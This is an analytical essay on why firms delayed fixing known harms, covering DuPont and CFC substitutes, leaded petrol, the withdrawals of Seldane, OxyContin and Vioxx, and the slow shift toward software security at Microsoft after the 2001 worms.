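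*Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, a 2012 essay in Dialogue Earth by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., argues that technology mattered most. If available substitutes made the 1987 Montreal Protocol possible, serious technical progress should have come before it. Pielke points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Spray cans also fit this account well, since Congress dealt first with the uses that had ready alternatives and left the others for later.

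Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, calls the story of ready CFC substitutes "simply erroneous". In a statement that Grist printed in full, he grants that any competent chemist could have listed a couple of dozen candidates in 1974. But turning one into a product meant testing its toxicity, finding a way to make it in bulk and adapting the equipment that would use it. DuPont reported in 1979 that this would take ten years of research. Within about a year, the threat of regulation faded and the producers stopped their programmes. When the EPA asked DuPont about alternatives in mid-1986, the company gave the same answer as in 1979 because it had done no more work, but this time most of the audience found the answer encouraging. Parson dates the key technical advances from early 1988 onwards.

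If he is right, research should have risen and fallen with the threat of regulation. Research began after 1974, stopped around 1980 and resumed in 1986. According to Falkner, DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont was promising it by the end of 1990. As late as August 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* described users who knew of no alternative as efficient and durable as CFCs.

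Dugoua tested the two accounts by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate CFC substitutes. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The yearly numbers were low and roughly flat until 1987, then climbed. To rule out a general boom in chemical research, she compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Relative to these, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which weights the pollutants so that together they resemble the substitutes before the treaty, gave increases of about 135 and 180 per cent.

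Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had finished their inventions early and hidden them. She found that patenting climbed gradually, whereas hidden inventions would have produced a sudden spike once the treaty created a market. Trade secrets were hard to keep in this industry, and several companies were working on the same molecules, so any company with a finished substitute should have rushed to patent it.

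Dugoua's comparison can't separate the treaty's effect from that of other events affecting CFCs in those years. The Montreal Protocol didn't affect the air pollutants she used for comparison, but neither did the ozone hole or the Trends Panel, and the rise in patents becomes statistically significant only in 1989. Worried consumers were probably not the main cause, because Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for substitutes that had no use in consumer appliances. The expectation of still stricter rules remains a possible cause, but that would support Parson's view that the threat of regulation mattered, rather than the treaty text.

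The dates fit Parson's account better for everything except spray cans. Pielke is right that the prospect of substitutes mattered, since the case for a phase-out grew stronger when the industry admitted it could produce them within five years. Falkner adds that after 1987 governments tightened the treaty largely in step with what producers and users had learned to do. The technology followed the first threat of regulation and then made the later rules easier to agree on.

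Maxwell and Briscoe's account is also closer to Parson's than it may seem. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. His description fits an article that Maxwell co-wrote that year with Sanford Weiner. By 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe mentioned a breakthrough only as something the Europeans had suspected, and they called DuPont's actual progress limited.

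The new business was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Instead of waiting for its replacement solvent, electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. This eliminated the most profitable part of the remaining CFC trade. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute.

### What the delay cost

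In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021), Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, including McFarland, the former DuPont scientist, modelled a world that began cutting CFCs in 1975 using measures they judge were feasible at the time. In their scenario, nearly all spray cans stop using CFCs, makers of insulating foam halve their use of them, and HCFC-22, already in production, replaces one common CFC in a fifth of its refrigerant uses from 1980. The ozone hole would still have formed, but ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the poles would have peaked about 30 per cent lower, and the hole would close some 25 years earlier than scientists now expect.

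This is partly hindsight, because manufacturers announced the foam technology and recycling equipment behind the scenario only in 1989, after the treaty had given them a reason to develop both. But the fix for sprays was clearly available, and European producers still sold CFCs for them for years after the American ban.

No substitute was ready for most refrigeration in 1980, so the years that followed don't count as incentive lag, though weak incentives may have prolonged the wait. DuPont estimated in 1979 that it needed ten years to develop substitutes, and in 1986 that it needed five. Those estimates imply that if DuPont had continued its research in 1980 instead of suspending it, substitutes would have been ready between 1985 and 1990. The suspension may have delayed substitutes by five years or hardly at all.

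### How lead stayed in petrol for fifty years

DuPont was also involved in leaded petrol, which had alternatives from the start. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault that limited their power. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, argues that they had found other additives, at least one of them technically better, but a penny's worth of lead would treat a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated in 1923 that GM could make three cents a gallon on a fifth of the market, or about $36 million a year. Scientists at Yale, Harvard and elsewhere warned GM of the danger. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 without any safety research.

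By the autumn of 1924 seven workers had died at the GM and DuPont plants that made the additive. In October five more died within a week at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, after hallucinations so violent that some of the sick had to be put in straitjackets. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. At a federal conference in May 1925 the companies argued that they had no alternative. They had in fact studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and a few months after the conference a Standard Oil executive wrote privately that petrol blended with benzene was as good as the leaded kind or better. (Benzene causes cancer, so that blend would have brought a hazard of its own.)

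A government committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol. Its evidence came from a small number of people, all exposed for a short time, and it warned that heavier use might prove more dangerous and that the research must continue. For the next forty years, almost all of that research came from the lead industry. The leading figure in this research, Robert Kehoe, was both a university professor and medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which GM, Standard Oil and DuPont had set up to sell the lead additive. Kehoe taught that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a certain threshold. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) adds that the industry could prevent scientists from publishing without its approval.

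The Bayway deaths were front-page news, so the kind of secrecy that protected PFOA cannot explain the delay. But those deaths came from acute poisoning in a factory, while the threat to the general public was the slow accumulation of lead. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a 1925 warning from the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger.

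The geochemist Clair Patterson found independent evidence of lead pollution by accident. While trying to work out the age of the Earth, he discovered that lead was contaminating everything in his laboratory. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained a thousand times its natural amount of lead. The next year Kehoe told a Senate committee that leaded petrol was no danger to public health, and Patterson lost his research funding.

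### Catalytic converters and the health rule

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in carbon monoxide and smog-forming pollutants. Carmakers chose to meet the limits with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that breaks these pollutants down but is ruined by lead. On 10 January 1973 the EPA therefore ordered that one unleaded grade be generally available by 1 July 1974, in time for the 1975 models. Cars with converters could not use leaded petrol, so its market shrank as they were sold. GM now needed unleaded petrol for its new cars, and it no longer earned anything from the lead additive because it and Standard Oil had sold the additive's maker, the Ethyl Corporation, in 1962.

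A second rule, meant to protect people from lead, took longer. The EPA proposed it in February 1972 and rewrote it after industry attacked the evidence. It issued the final version only after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order requiring a decision within 30 days. EPA (1973) set a limit of 1.7 grams of lead per gallon by July 1975, falling to 0.6 grams by July 1978, and estimated the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Lead additive producers sued and lost in 1976. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*, the phase-down began only that year, about two years after the deadline for unleaded pumps.

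The converter thus shifted the market towards unleaded petrol before the evidence on lead poisoning did. Opponents of the health rule argued at the time that this made it unnecessary, since leaded petrol would disappear as old cars were scrapped. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, answer that this would have taken too long. They also feared that carmakers would find a way to meet the smog limits with leaded fuel, which would have eliminated the commercial reason for removing lead.

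The two rules had separate purposes, but their effects overlapped. The health limit applied to the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, including unleaded. If half of a refinery's output was unleaded, the other half could contain about 1.2 grams of lead per gallon and the refinery would still meet the 0.6-gram limit. Some of the reduction that the health rule required would therefore have come from drivers buying cars with converters, so the dates alone can't show how much each rule contributed.

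The health rule clearly mattered in the 1980s. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed abolishing the lead limits, but the EPA reversed course in 1985. Galst and Glavinskas credit evidence of harm at low doses as one of the arguments against abolition. The agency's analysis, summarized in Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, found that the benefits of cutting lead exceeded the costs by $700 million in 1985, largely through savings on medical care and car maintenance. The last step of the American phase-out came in 1996. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of small children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and around 2000.

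The pressure from the converter was also only partly commercial. Carmakers needed it because Congress had regulated other pollutants to protect public health, so a law aimed mainly at those pollutants made lead a problem for a powerful industry.

### Comparing the two gaps

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | 1985, ozone hole (theory in 1974) | 1923–24, deaths of workers |
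| First knowledge inside the companies | 1974, as a theory | before sales began in 1923 |
| First feasible fix | by 1975 for sprays, about 1990 for much refrigeration | 1920s, alcohol and benzene blends |
| First commercial pressure | 1975 for sprays, 1986 for other uses | 1970–73, catalytic converters |
| Fix in general use | 1978 for American sprays, mid-1990s for other uses in rich countries | 1985–96 in the United States, 2021 worldwide |

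Ending CFC use took about ten years from the first measured damage, or just over twenty from the warning. American spray cans stopped using CFCs before anyone had measured damage, because customers acted on a theory and the alternative was cheap. Ending leaded petrol in America took between 62 and 73 years from the factory deaths, and nearly fifty of those years were incentive lag. Counting from Patterson's 1965 evidence of general contamination gives 20 to 31 years, but such evidence came so late partly because of the industry's hold on research.

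Scientific findings did more to determine when CFC use ended. DuPont changed its position about a year after news of the ozone hole, and again within days of the Trends Panel's report. It could respond quickly because it expected to sell the replacement. The makers of lead additives had no comparable product to sell, and they fought the removal of lead to the end. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how the additive maker Octel ran advertisements in New Zealand in the 1990s linking unleaded petrol with cancer.

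Removing lead to protect catalytic converters also did little for countries whose cars had none. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when UNEP began a campaign of technical help and refinery upgrades on health grounds. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol within four years. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, and some aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

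## Why were Seldane and the original OxyContin withdrawn when they were?

Seldane, an allergy pill, and the original OxyContin, a strong painkiller, both harmed people for years before their makers took them off the American market. By then, each maker had a newer version ready to sell, much as DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. DuPont needed a treaty to keep the old product from competing with the new one, but a drug maker may need only a ruling from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the old drug was withdrawn for safety reasons.

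### How a safety withdrawal keeps out generics

The maker of a new drug has to run clinical trials to show the FDA that the drug works and is safe enough. Since 1984 the maker of a generic, or cheap copy, has been able to skip most of that testing by showing that the copy matches a drug on the FDA's list of approved products. FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013) explains that if the original has been withdrawn from the market, the FDA must determine why before it approves a copy. If the maker withdrew the original for reasons of safety or effectiveness, the FDA takes it off the list, and no generic can rely on it. If the maker had some other reason, such as poor sales, the FDA can still approve generics.

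Suppose a company sells a pill with three years left on its patent and has developed a safer version with ten years of protection. If the old pill stays on the market, cheap copies of it will compete with the new one after three years. If the company withdraws the old pill and the FDA accepts that safety was the reason, those copies never reach the market. The extra profit from the fix, *G* in the inequality, then includes the profit on sales that the copies would have taken. The company also has a new reason to talk about a hazard it may have spent years playing down, because it gains this protection only if the FDA accepts that the hazard was real.

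Gaffney (2015) reports in *How Often Does FDA Withdraw Drugs Using Discontinuation Petitions* that such rulings are rare. Rivals can also sometimes use a different, more expensive kind of application, according to RAPS's *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn* (2013).

### Seldane and its replacement

The FDA approved Seldane in May 1985. It was the first antihistamine in the United States that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo. The pill contains terfenadine, which the liver quickly converts into fexofenadine, the compound that relieves the allergy. Liver disease and several common drugs, including the antibiotic erythromycin, can block the conversion. Terfenadine then builds up in the blood and slows the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

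FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997) lists the attempts to solve this with warnings. The maker, Hoechst Marion Roussel, wrote to doctors and pharmacists in 1990, 1992 and 1996, and added a boxed warning to the label in 1992. Dangerous prescriptions became much less common but did not stop, and pharmacies' computer checks missed some of them. Patients also kept leftover pills from one allergy season to the next, and might take one while on an antibiotic, long after being warned.

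The FDA had meanwhile encouraged Hoechst to develop fexofenadine as a separate drug, because it did not affect the heart as Seldane did. The agency approved it on 25 July 1996 under the name Allegra. At the launch, Hoechst said it had no plans to stop selling Seldane, according to *HMR Seldane marketing future under discussion at FDA*, a report in the trade newsletter The Pink Sheet.

On 13 January 1997 the FDA announced that it wanted Seldane off the market. The Spokesman-Review's *Seldane Should Be Taken Off Market, Fda Says* put the deaths blamed on the drug at "perhaps hundreds" and quoted a company spokesman who promised to fight. Hoechst asked for a formal hearing in February, as did Baker Norton, which held the approval for a generic version. France suspended terfenadine's approval for a year (The Pharma Letter's *France withdraws HMR's Teldane approval*). In November a European committee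 recommended withdrawing the version that contained a decongestant (EMA's *Opinion of the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products* (1997)).

In America, Hoechst also sold Seldane-D, a version with a decongestant, and Allegra had no equivalent until the FDA approved Allegra-D on 29 December 1997. That same day, the FDA announced Hoechst's plan to remove both Seldane products (FDA (1997)). Sales ended on 1 February 1998, and Baker Norton stopped selling its generic too (FDA (1998)). Hoechst still would not give up its legal approval for the drug, according to The Pink Sheet's *HMR Seldane Family To Be Discontinued Feb. 1*. Both companies dropped their requests for a hearing that summer. FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1998) withdrew the approvals effective 4 November and ruled out any new generics based on them.

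### Was the timing medical or commercial?

The FDA gave a medical explanation for its timing. It had considered Seldane worth the risks even after two other non-drowsy antihistamines, Hismanal and Claritin, reached the market in 1988 and 1993, because people respond differently to similar drugs and some patients might do well only on Seldane. That reason no longer applied once Allegra was available, because Allegra contained the same molecule that Seldane produced in the body. Patients could switch without losing any benefit, so the agency now considered even a small risk of death too high.

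Hemant Shah, a drug industry analyst, disagreed, telling the Washington Post, "If this is a bad drug today, it was a bad drug a year ..." The FDA's reasoning answers his objection, because the agency judges a drug's safety by weighing its risks against its benefits, and the benefits depend on the alternatives. But the agency gave no estimate of how many patients needed Seldane and could not have taken Claritin instead. If there were very few, the case for withdrawal was already strong in 1993.

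The FDA's timing also had a commercial side. A court had ruled that a generic from Ivax, Baker Norton's parent company, would not infringe Hoechst's patent. The Pink Sheet reported that the FDA was deliberating faster because it would soon have to decide on this generic, which a safety withdrawal would keep off the market. The FDA approved the generic in the same month it proposed to ban terfenadine. The agency had no profit to make from Allegra, but it had a reason to act before a cheap new supply of terfenadine spread.

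Hoechst had good reason to delay a ban on Seldane, even though a ban would have removed its generic competitor and Allegra had five years of protection from copies. Seldane still brought in about $150 million a year, down from a peak of some $500 million, and pharmacists had filled 6.5 million prescriptions for it in the first eleven months of 1996. Allegra had only about 5 per cent of the market, and only 7 per cent of its new patients had come from Seldane, according to The Pharma Letter's *HMR pushes Allegra as it faces possible Seldane ban*. If Seldane had disappeared at once, many of its users might have switched to Claritin. A delay gave Hoechst time to move them to Allegra, through a campaign the newsletter called "aggressive".

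The wait for Allegra-D supports this reading. By January 1997 the FDA had already decided that patients on Seldane-D could take Allegra and a separate decongestant, a minor inconvenience compared with the risk to the heart. Hoechst still kept both Seldane products on sale until it had a replacement for each. The eighteen months between Allegra's approval and the end of Seldane sales are therefore mostly incentive lag. The years before that are harder to classify, because warnings had removed much of the danger and no exact substitute existed yet.

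Seldane's withdrawal left the industry wondering what the FDA would do when safer versions of other approved drugs appeared. BioCentury's *Implications of FDA's Seldane decision* (1997) raised that question within a week. With OxyContin, the maker itself asked for the ban.

### OxyContin before the new pill

The FDA approved Purdue Pharma's OxyContin on 12 December 1995. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, is an opioid that doctors had used for decades. Purdue's innovation was a pill that held a large dose and released it over 12 hours. Anyone who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. Yet the original FDA-approved label stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Annual sales grew from $44.8 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2003 (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018, *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*).

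People inside Purdue heard about the abuse early. Advisory Board (2018), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported that prosecutors found 117 notes written by sales representatives between 1997 and 1999 that contained the words "street value", "crush" or "snort". Company emails also showed a rising number of reports of misuse, addiction and crime through the late 1990s and early 2000s. In 2001 Purdue stopped selling its largest pill, and the FDA strengthened the warnings on the label.

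In May 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading the public about OxyContin's risks and paid more than $600 million, equal to about five months of sales at the 2003 rate. Less than six months later it applied for approval of a new version, with a polymer that made the tablet harder to crush and turned it into a gel when wet (Zhang and Guth, 2021, *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*). The FDA approved it on 5 April 2010. Purdue shipped the last of the old pills on 5 August and began shipping only the new ones four days later, at the same price and without public notice.

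It is not clear when Purdue could first have made this pill. Several companies were working on tamper-resistant opioids at about the same time, and Purdue was the first to bring one to market, so the fix was probably not available in the 1990s. But Purdue can hardly have developed and tested a new tablet in the six months after its guilty plea, so it must have started earlier, when it already faced lawsuits and could see that its patents would expire.

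### The ruling of 16 April 2013

Within three months of Purdue ending shipments of the old pills, law firms and consultants had filed two petitions asking the FDA to rule that Purdue had withdrawn them for reasons other than safety. Such a ruling would have allowed generics of the original. Purdue Pharma's *Citizen Petition* (2012) argued that the withdrawal was for safety reasons. Purdue said it had always intended the new version to offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and that data on abuse now confirmed that it did.

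The FDA ruled for Purdue on 16 April 2013, the day a patent on the original OxyContin was due to expire (Karst, 2013). On the same day it allowed Purdue to describe the new pill's resistance to abuse on its label. The agency's reasoning was similar to that in the Seldane case. Both versions of OxyContin relieved pain equally well, but the old one was easier to abuse, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

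Hoechst had refused to give up its approval for Seldane, but Purdue asked the FDA in March 2013 to cancel the approval for the original OxyContin. Purdue waived its right to a hearing, and the FDA formally cancelled the approval that August. Companies fight safety rulings that they expect to lose money from, but may request one themselves if they expect to profit from it.

That doesn't show that Purdue changed the pill only to keep out generics. It stopped selling the original 32 months before the patent expired and only four months after the FDA approved the replacement. A company concerned mainly about abuse would have moved that quickly, but so would one that wanted its patients on the new pill well before generic copies of the old one arrived. The ruling may also have been worth less to Purdue than the date suggests, because generic makers still had to get past other OxyContin patents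 in litigation, according to Citeline's *Patent Expiration May Not Help OxyContin Generics*.

Companies discontinue old versions of drugs as generics approach, even when safety is not the issue. GaBI Online's *Market evolution of new drug formulations* (2019) summarizes a study by Beall and colleagues of 17 drugs that the FDA first approved in 2002. Over the next 15 years, the makers brought out 21 new versions of nine of them, and in three cases they discontinued the original shortly before generics were due. With only 17 drugs, the share discontinued this way is very uncertain, and the timing can only suggest a motive. But the pattern means that Purdue's switch to a new version of OxyContin would have looked much the same even if nobody had been crushing the pills.

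The FDA did not give every company this protection. Endo Pharmaceuticals had replaced its own opioid, Opana ER, with a crush-resistant version and wanted the same ruling. It sued the agency to get a faster answer, and lost. The FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (June 2013) found that Endo had not withdrawn the original for reasons of safety or effectiveness, so generics of it could stay on the market. Endo had a similar commercial motive to Purdue's, which suggests that the FDA looked at the evidence for each pill and did not simply do what the brand-name maker wanted.

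### Did the new pill save lives?

The new OxyContin was harder to abuse. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that the share of Americans who said they misused OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014.

Purdue also had to carry out four studies for the FDA, which outside advisers reviewed in September 2020. MDedge, a medical news service, gives the results:

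| People or records studied | Result after the change |
|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people with drug problems | injecting and snorting of OxyContin fell by up to 52%, compared with other opioids |
| 308,465 calls to poison centres | calls about deliberate OxyContin use fell by up to 28% |
| 63,528 people entering treatment | OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27%, compared with other opioids |
| 297,836 patients on OxyContin and 659,673 on other opioids | no evidence of any effect on overdoses |

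The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new pill had reduced snorting and injecting. Only two thought it had reduced abuse of OxyContin overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA's reviewers wrote that it was unclear whether the change had "a net public health benefit".

One reason is that people who were already addicted could switch to another drug. The American heroin death rate had changed little for a decade, but it rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014. Much else happened in those years, including changes to state prescribing rules and a crackdown on Florida clinics that sold opioids freely, so Alpert and colleagues compared states to isolate the effect of the new pill. If the pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had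 been most common, and they did. Before 2010, high-misuse and low-misuse states had nearly identical levels and trends of heroin deaths. Afterwards, each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse due to the new pill came with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. If the same relationship held across the whole country, the new pill would explain up to 80 per cent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change.

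Evans and colleagues reached a similar result by using a statistical test to find the month in which each trend most likely changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, when Purdue switched pills, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. The increase was largest in states where both heroin and oxycodone had been common beforehand. They estimated that for every opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one more death from heroin.

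The longer-run estimates are worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the comparison of states to 2017. By then dealers were mixing heroin and cocaine with fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, and deaths from it also rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been high. Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill raised the overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, or nearly 38,000 deaths in 2017 alone. The 2017 figure calls for caution because it depends on estimating what would have happened in a country with no OxyContin misuse at all, and no state was close to that. Powell and Pacula warn that they may be extrapolating too far.

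Zhang and Guth dispute the link between OxyContin and heroin. They used federal records, recently made public by a court, of every oxycodone pill sold between 2006 and 2014. OxyContin made up only 3 per cent of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, and around 20 per cent by strength. In cities with high OxyContin misuse, sales of generic oxycodone made up for about 68 per cent of the fall in OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose in places that had used a lot of generic oxycodone rather than a lot of OxyContin, and the rise was not statistically significant until 2012. When Zhang and Guth left generic oxycodone out of their calculations, they got the same result as the earlier studies, which suggests that the effects those studies attributed to OxyContin came from generic oxycodone.

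This objection is serious, but it doesn't settle the matter. Places with a lot of OxyContin misuse often had a lot of other opioid misuse too, which makes the two hard to separate. Powell and Pacula controlled for painkiller misuse in general and still found that deaths rose with OxyContin misuse in particular. Zhang and Guth's account also has trouble explaining why heroin deaths started rising the month after Purdue changed the pill. None of the four studies found that the change reduced total deaths, though they disagree about whether it increased them or had no effect.

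People crushing OxyContin brought Purdue lawsuits, prosecutors and bad publicity. The company had no comparable reason to care what happened to the same people after they switched to heroin or another company's oxycodone. A fix that pays can therefore reduce the harm attributed to one product without reducing total harm. Until 2016 no other company sold a crush-resistant oxycodone pill, and in 2019 such versions still made up only 2 per cent of American opioid prescriptions. Requiring every company to adopt them might not have helped much. According to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, opponents of such a rule in Canada could point out that most opioid deaths there did not involve snorting or injecting pills meant to be swallowed. Addiction treatment would have reached people whichever drug they used, but Alpert and colleagues note that it received less attention and money than efforts to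 restrict supply.

### Vioxx, which had no replacement

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx without a successor to sell in the United States. In 2000 a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which would have made Vioxx look dangerous by comparison. A warning was added to the label in 2002. In September 2004 a second trial found that heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common with Vioxx as with a placebo. Naproxen could not explain that result, and within about a week Merck took Vioxx off the market worldwide, giving up sales of about $2.5 billion a year. Merck had a similar drug, Arcoxia, on sale in Europe, but the FDA never approved it.

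Vioxx shows that a company may withdraw a very profitable drug without a replacement. The withdrawal may still have spared Merck a larger loss, since every prescription after the second trial would have been very hard to defend in court. Merck later settled most of the American lawsuits for $4.85 billion, less than two years of Vioxx sales. Merck withdrew the drug when clear evidence of harm arrived, but it had been in no hurry to get that evidence. The second trial was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, and its safety monitoring revealed the harm to the heart.

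| | Seldane | OxyContin | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | by 1990 | 1997–99 | 2000 |
| First knowledge inside the company | by 1990 | 1997–99, sales staff | 2000, disputed until 2004 |
| First feasible fix | 1996, Allegra | by late 2007, new pill | 2000, withdrawal |
| First commercial pressure | 1996–97, Allegra and a generic | by 2007, prosecution and expiring patents | by 2004, lawsuits |
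| Fix in general use | February 1998 | August 2010 | September 2004 |

The gap before withdrawal was about eight years for Seldane, eleven to thirteen for OxyContin and four for Vioxx, the only one of the three without a replacement. Three cases are too few to show that replacements delay withdrawal. Vioxx also had evidence against it from large randomized trials, and no warning could make it safer the way a warning to avoid certain antibiotics did for Seldane.

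Substitutes do seem to speed up withdrawal across a wider range of drugs. "Me too" drugs, which work in much the same way as a drug already on sale, have tended to leave the market sooner after a safety signal than the first drugs of their kind. This fits the FDA's reasoning about Seldane, since patients lose little when a drug with close equivalents disappears. It also fits a commercial explanation, since a drug with many competitors usually earns less and its maker has less to defend. But doctors and regulators know what to look for in the second drug of a kind, so part of the difference may come from quicker recognition of the harm rather than from the substitutes.

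## What made software companies start paying for security?

Unlike drug makers, who must convince the FDA that a pill is safe enough before selling it, software makers have rarely needed permission to sell their products. For decades, they also hardly ever had to pay when intruders got in through a flaw in their code. Many weaknesses remained for years after specialists had described both the problem and the remedy, including memory errors in Windows, the unencrypted web and the magnetic stripe on American bank cards. In each of these three cases, a different kind of pressure made companies act.

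### Why buyers could not reward secure software

Customers can reward a safe product only if they can recognise one. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that software buyers usually can't, and he used the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to show what follows. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, and the price drops to $1,000. A company that spends extra on security is like the owner of a good car, because its customers can try a new feature in an afternoon but may not learn of a security flaw for years.

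Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore later also concluded that a program's makers earn nothing extra by making it safer, because most of its users cannot judge how secure it is (reprinted on the security blog TaoSecurity in *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

Independent laboratories could in principle tell buyers which products are secure. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. European governments then let vendors pay for the evaluations, as did the international scheme that followed, so vendors shopped around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about six disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory, though disputed evaluations are the ones where something is likely to have gone wrong.

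Many of the victims weren't customers. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian said that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it being used against Amazon or Microsoft. He proposed charging the networks the traffic came from, since they could make their users install protection.

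Customers who suffered a loss had usually signed away their claim. Software licences typically offer the program "as is" and limit damages to the price paid. In 1993 a bug in Timberline's software caused the building company Mortenson to submit a bid that was $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the supreme court of Washington, Microsoft's home state, held that the licence's limit on damages was binding. The bug was not a security flaw, but the same kind of clause protected companies whose software let intruders in.

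Security also slowed companies down. A program becomes more useful as more people use it and more developers write for it, so the first product to become popular may keep the market for years. Anderson argued that this made it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict controls would have made it harder to write programs for Windows, and Microsoft needed those programs to attract users. In the inequality, the expected sanction *S* and the lost sales *R* were close to zero, and the extra profit *G* could be negative.

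### Microsoft and the worms of 2001

Many of the worst flaws in Windows were memory errors, in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some data and then fails to check that the data fits. The excess data overwrites whatever is next to it in memory, and an attacker who chooses the data carefully can sometimes take control of the machine. A study for the US Air Force described the problem in 1972. As Anderson notes, security specialists have also known since the early 1970s that finding and patching such flaws one by one doesn't make a system secure.

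In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It spread partly by exploiting a memory error and disrupted roughly 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. But those machines ran Unix, and few of Microsoft's customers were online. Microsoft began to face the same danger when it started selling web servers, the programs that deliver web pages. By June 1999 it was repairing a serious memory error in one of them.

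In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through another memory error in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. Within days the research firm Gartner, whose advice many large companies follow when they buy technology, told businesses hit by both worms to start looking for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Buyers who couldn't judge security themselves could now rely on a well-known adviser's judgment.

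Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on 15 January 2002 that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. Gates wrote that Microsoft had won customers by adding features, but when employees had to weigh a feature against a security problem, "we need to choose security". His reasons were largely commercial. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a set of tools for building online services, and people would not use it unless they trusted it. He also wrote that a flaw in any product now damaged customers' view of the whole company.

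The Register was unimpressed, writing that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get Microsoft to make one simple change to its email program. *Gates* (Fisher, 2002), a report for the trade magazine eWeek, also described the memo as an effort to repair the company's reputation before the .NET launch. Microsoft itself traced the memo to Code Red, Nimda and an earlier attack by email in *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012).

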